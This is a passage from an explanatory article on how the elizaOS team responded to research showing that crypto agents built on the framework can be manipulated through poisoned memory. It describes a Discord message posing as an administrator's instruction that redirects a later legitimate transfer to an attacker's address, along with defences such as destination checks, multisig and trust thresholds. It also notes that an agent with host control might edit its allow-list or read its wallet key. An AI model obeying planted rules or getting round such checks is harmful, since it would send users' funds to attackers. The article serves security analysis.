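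Patlan and colleagues see better models as the more general solution, because these would leave the agent free to act. They call for "fiduciarily responsible" language models, which would recognise that they are handling someone else's money and weigh risks as an auditor or a financial officer would. Such a model might well refuse to send Bob's ETH anywhere except the address in the request. It would have more trouble with a polite, plausible but false notice that a supplier's address had changed. Criminals also use such notices to deceive human finance staff, and companies supplement their staff's judgement with signing limits and second approvals. The researchers' conclusion likewise combines better training with memory systems that enforce integrity and keep users' entries apart.

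## How Walters and the elizaOS team answered

Walters was planning access controls before the Princeton and Sentient team published its attack. According to elizaOS's digest of 16 February 2025, he planned for version 2 of the framework to have several agents work together, with privileges tied to their roles. An agent responsible for compliance, for example, could stop another from posting on social media.

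Most of that digest concerns the takeover of Walters's X account. Someone had used the account to post links to two fake elizaOS sites, which promoted a bogus exchange of old tokens for new ones. People who connected their wallets to the sites and signed transactions reported losing their funds, $40,000 in one case. According to elizaOS's digest of the following day, Walters said the account had been taken over despite two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to the password. jin, who later found the secrets flaw, proposed putting official announcements on a blockchain, where users could verify them.

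About five weeks later an intruder got into the account again, this time through a connected app (outside software with permission to use the account). elizaOS reports that the intruder advertised a fraudulent presale and that the team removed the links. The team was discussing the Princeton paper in the same days, so users had to judge both a real security warning from a company that the project saw as a rival and a fake offer from the founder's own account.

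### First reactions in March 2025

elizaOS's digest of 24 March describes competitors such as Sentient as using the paper to spread "FUD", short for fear, uncertainty and doubt, which is crypto slang for damaging talk. The digests summarise conversations, so the word may be the summary's and not any team member's. Some members wanted to organise a response in which core contributors would explain the mechanism to non-technical readers.

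A maintainer, Odilitime, was more concerned with the findings. The team was still working out how far the findings overlapped with problems it already knew about, and planned to explain plugin isolation more clearly. Odilitime also mentioned direct contact between the two teams, but it is unclear from the digest whether this happened before publication, when it could have given the project time to prepare a fix.

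Plugin isolation, which keeps one plugin from using another's credentials, was poorly suited to the problem. elizaOS's *Daily Report* (2025) states that trading plugins were isolated at the time, while the safety of other plugins depended on their authors and on the language model. But in the Discord-to-X attack, the correct plugin used the correct key to sign a transfer to the wrong address. The attacker did not need to bypass isolation, so documenting it better would not have addressed the attack.

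In the public discussion channel, a user asked whether the vulnerability that Sentient had posted about was real. A participant called witch dismissed the post as a bid for attention and said that all agent frameworks had the problem and that plugins existed to fix it. Yet elizaOS's digest of that discussion lists developing such plugins as a task still to be done, and attributes the suggestion to witch. In the developers' channel, someone asked whether a plugin could be built to verify a user's identity, and got no answer.

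DorianD, a community member, came closer to a solution by proposing that the team explore multi-signature wallets, which need approval from more than one key, or keys split between several holders. A second signer could refuse a payment to the attacker's address, but only if that signer checked the address independently. Another Eliza agent with the same poisoned memory might approve it.

Walters posted on X during the same discussion. In elizaOS's paraphrase, he called for more red teaming of agents and argued that many of the problems came from a lack of good "trust primitives" for handling credentials, and so were not just agent problems. Trust primitives are basic tools that establish who someone is and what they may do.

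The call for red teaming was right, since a single Discord message had been enough to redirect a payment. The point about credentials fits the memory attack less well, because the attacker never obtained any. It better describes the takeover of Walters's X account, which may have prompted the post, and also describes the secrets flaw that the team found in December.

### Walters on payments and access controls

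Walters discussed payments at more length on 3 April 2025, in a live stream with a developer from Hedera, a public ledger network. According to the transcript in AlphaGrowth's *Based Hedera x Eliza (@shawmakesmagic) Devs Disrupting AI Agents Live* (2025), Walters had once thought that agents needed no protocols of their own, because they could talk to each other in the same channels as people. Deploying agents had changed this view. Walters now saw a need for "something we all agree to for payments and secrets", because a chat room could not handle these by itself.

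Walters gave the example of two people working on a project, who wouldn't send each other a private key on Discord but might use a Signal group and delete the messages afterwards. Agents would need something similar. A hired agent also has to receive the client's secrets and get the right access controls, which Walters called "the devil in the details".

This is a more candid account of the weakness than any in the March digests, since the Discord-to-X attack had used a chat room to redirect a payment.

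The Hedera developer demonstrated a private channel in which only two parties could post, each with their own key, so a stranger could not have planted a false record there. But such a channel is of little use to an agent that is supposed to learn from a whole community, and Walters was discussing how agents exchange secrets, not which memories they should trust.

### The exchange with Patlan

In May 2025 Walters responded to the research in comments to Ars Technica, according to Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks*. Walters said administrators can require validation and authentication before an agent makes a payment, but acknowledged that the research raises questions about agents as they gain more control of the computers they run on.

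Patlan replied that the attack could "counteract any role-based defenses". The planted memory changes the destination of a legitimate transfer rather than starting one itself, so "when the 'admin' calls transfer, the money will be sent to the attacker".

For example, an administrator might ask the agent to pay 1 ETH to address A after a stranger has planted a rule that all payments must go to address B. The code confirms that the administrator has the right role and allows the transfer. The model then fills in the details, following the planted rule and entering B as the recipient. The plugin checks that B is a valid address and signs the transaction. The stranger receives the money even though the role check worked as intended.

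The takeovers of Walters's X account were similar in this respect. Readers could confirm that a post came from the real account, but not who had written it.

To stop the payment to B, code has to check the destination. It could do this by using an allow-list, asking for a separate confirmation, or comparing the recipient with the address in the administrator's message. The comparison is the least trouble for the user, but it works only if the administrator has written out the address. If the administrator just asks the agent to pay Alice, the code has no address to compare, and the agent may take her address from the memory that the attacker has poisoned.

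Patlan's reply therefore rebuts Walters's point about authentication, but not necessarily his point about validation. An administrator can block the attack if validation includes a check on the destination, but elizaOS's sample transfer code left this work to the administrator. Walters described what a careful developer could build, but the attack the researchers had shown could happen to someone who used the framework without those additions.

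Patlan also claimed too much, because a role check would have stopped the plain request on X, and roles can govern memory as well as payments. Patlan and colleagues show in their paper that the text planted on Discord had a heading presenting it as a system administrator's instruction, and that it attributed the payment rule to the firm that built the agent. A model that reads only the text may treat these claims as true. Code that checked the sender's Discord role would find an ordinary member and could keep the rule out of any payment decision.

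| Check made by code | A stranger asks for money | An administrator pays A, but a planted rule says B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person asking have the right role? | Stops the payment | Allows the payment |
| Does the recipient match the request? | Allows the payment | Stops the payment |
| Did the payment rule come from someone with the right role? | Allows the payment | Keeps the rule from taking effect |

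An agent needs the first check and at least one of the others.

Computer use, the subject of Walters's concession, is harder to restrict than transfers. A transfer has only a few details, such as the amount, recipient, token and chain, and code can check each of them. A command to a computer can do almost anything, so a developer can't list every safe value in advance. An agent with enough control of its host might also be able to edit the allow-list or read the file that contains the wallet key.

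Sebastian Quinn, a director of Eliza Labs, responded separately on the company's behalf, telling the news site Decrypt that the paper was an early snapshot, that the project's openness had made the research possible, and that the paper had not directly led to any updates.

The first two points are fair. The researchers tested the software in early 2025, when version 2 was still in development, and anyone can read the code and run their own agent to attack. The third point weakens the first, though. Calling the paper a snapshot suggests that the software has since improved, but if the research led to no updates, any protection in later versions came from changes the team made for other reasons. Openness also helps users only if someone fixes the flaws that outsiders find.

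### Sentient's interest in the result

The complaint about a competitor has some basis. Two of the paper's five authors, Peiyao Sheng and Pramod Viswanath, list the Sentient Foundation as an affiliation, although Viswanath also lists Princeton. Himanshu Tyagi, a co-founder of Sentient, told Tech Brew that the team chose elizaOS as "the most popular open-source agentic framework in crypto". He also advised companies to use frameworks with more auditing or research behind them. A rival could gain if that advice led developers to leave elizaOS.

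This interest may have affected the choice of target, the word "fatal" in the paper's subtitle and the way Sentient promoted the work on X. It is much less likely to have affected the result, because the paper reproduces the planted message in full, the transfer is on Sepolia's public ledger, and the benchmark's code is open. Readers can check this evidence without trusting Sentient. The Financial Cryptography conference also accepted the paper.

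In the conference version, Patlan and colleagues also credited elizaOS with blocking many simple prompt injections. They left out the plain request on X, which was probably the most embarrassing result for the project. These would be strange choices in a paper meant to damage a competitor.

witch's argument that every framework has the problem is a better one, and the researchers largely agree with it. They warn of the same danger in robotics and personal assistants. The 2026 tests on agents outside cryptocurrency support them. But the team made live attacks on only one crypto framework, so its results can't show whether elizaOS was more vulnerable than its rivals or simply more popular. The same attack on several frameworks would have answered the complaint about bias and been more useful to developers choosing between them. For people who already had money in an Eliza agent, it made no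 difference how many other agents shared the flaw.

### What the team did afterwards

The project was improving its security in the same days it was discussing the paper. elizaOS lists one change that encrypted secrets entered through the graphical interface and another that added a "salt" (an extra value that makes encrypted data harder to unlock) to agents' secrets. Neither change would have stopped the memory attack, and the project's summaries don't present them as responses to the paper.

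If a developer didn't set a salt, elizaOS reported an error but still used a default value, which anyone could read in the public code. In December 2025, after jin's audit, the team decided that a blank salt should cause an error in production instead of using the default, according to elizaOS.

A third change in March was more relevant to the problem of false memories. It displayed which client, such as Discord or X, each message in the agent's memory had come from. This could help an owner trace a suspicious entry, but it did not stop the model from acting on that entry.

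Walters followed up on red teaming. In December 2025 elizaOS reported that he was building Crucible, an application for continuous security testing. jin's audit that month also suggests that the team had begun to attack its own software. A useful test of Crucible would be whether it plants a false rule in one conversation and then checks for a wrong payment in another, because testing each message separately would miss a delayed attack.

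The team's record with outside researchers is weaker. In March 2025 the team was discussing a partnership with Immunefi, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws. DorianD suggested that fees from the plugin registry could help fund the bounties. In April 2026, a researcher known as kullai found vulnerabilities in elizaOS and asked about a bounty. Odilitime confirmed that the project had none, according to elizaOS's digest of 18 April.

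The process that followed was informal. Another participant, stan0473, first suggested that kullai open a public issue or submit a code change, which could have revealed the flaws to attackers before the team had fixed them. kullai objected and sent the details privately, for free, to Odilitime, who acknowledged them. The digest lists formal disclosure guidelines only as something to consider.

By May 2026, Milady, a related project that had become the team's priority, had a written *Security Policy*. In it, the "Milady / elizaOS team" gives researchers an email address and promises to acknowledge reports within two business days. The team aims to fix critical flaws within seven days and generally allows 90 days between a report and public disclosure.

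These terms are sensible, but the team had not finished implementing them. The fingerprint of the encryption key for confidential reports was still a placeholder, and a checklist still included a step to confirm that at least two people monitored the mailbox. The policy also excludes third-party plugins that the elizaOS organisation doesn't maintain, even though such a plugin may control a wallet. It doesn't specify whether using a false memory to persuade an agent counts as a vulnerability.

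elizaOS has also added the kind of tool that Walters asked for in March 2025. elizaOS's *Trust (runtime)* describes "trust primitives" that assign trust levels to people and agents and can require a minimum level before a sensitive operation. A developer has to switch the feature on. With a suitable threshold, it could stop a stranger from ordering a transfer.

A trust threshold alone would not protect the administrator who asks to pay address A. The administrator is trusted, so the request passes, and a rule planted in the agent's memory can still change the address to B. The features elizaOS highlights, which are trust scores, restricted actions, trust between agents and reputation, apply to people and agents, not to the text in an agent's memory. elizaOS now stores an author identifier with each memory, so a developer could combine these identifiers with trust scores to ignore payment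 rules from anyone below a certain trust level. Because trust levels can change over time, the developer would also have to prevent an attacker from earning a high score through weeks of friendly conversation.
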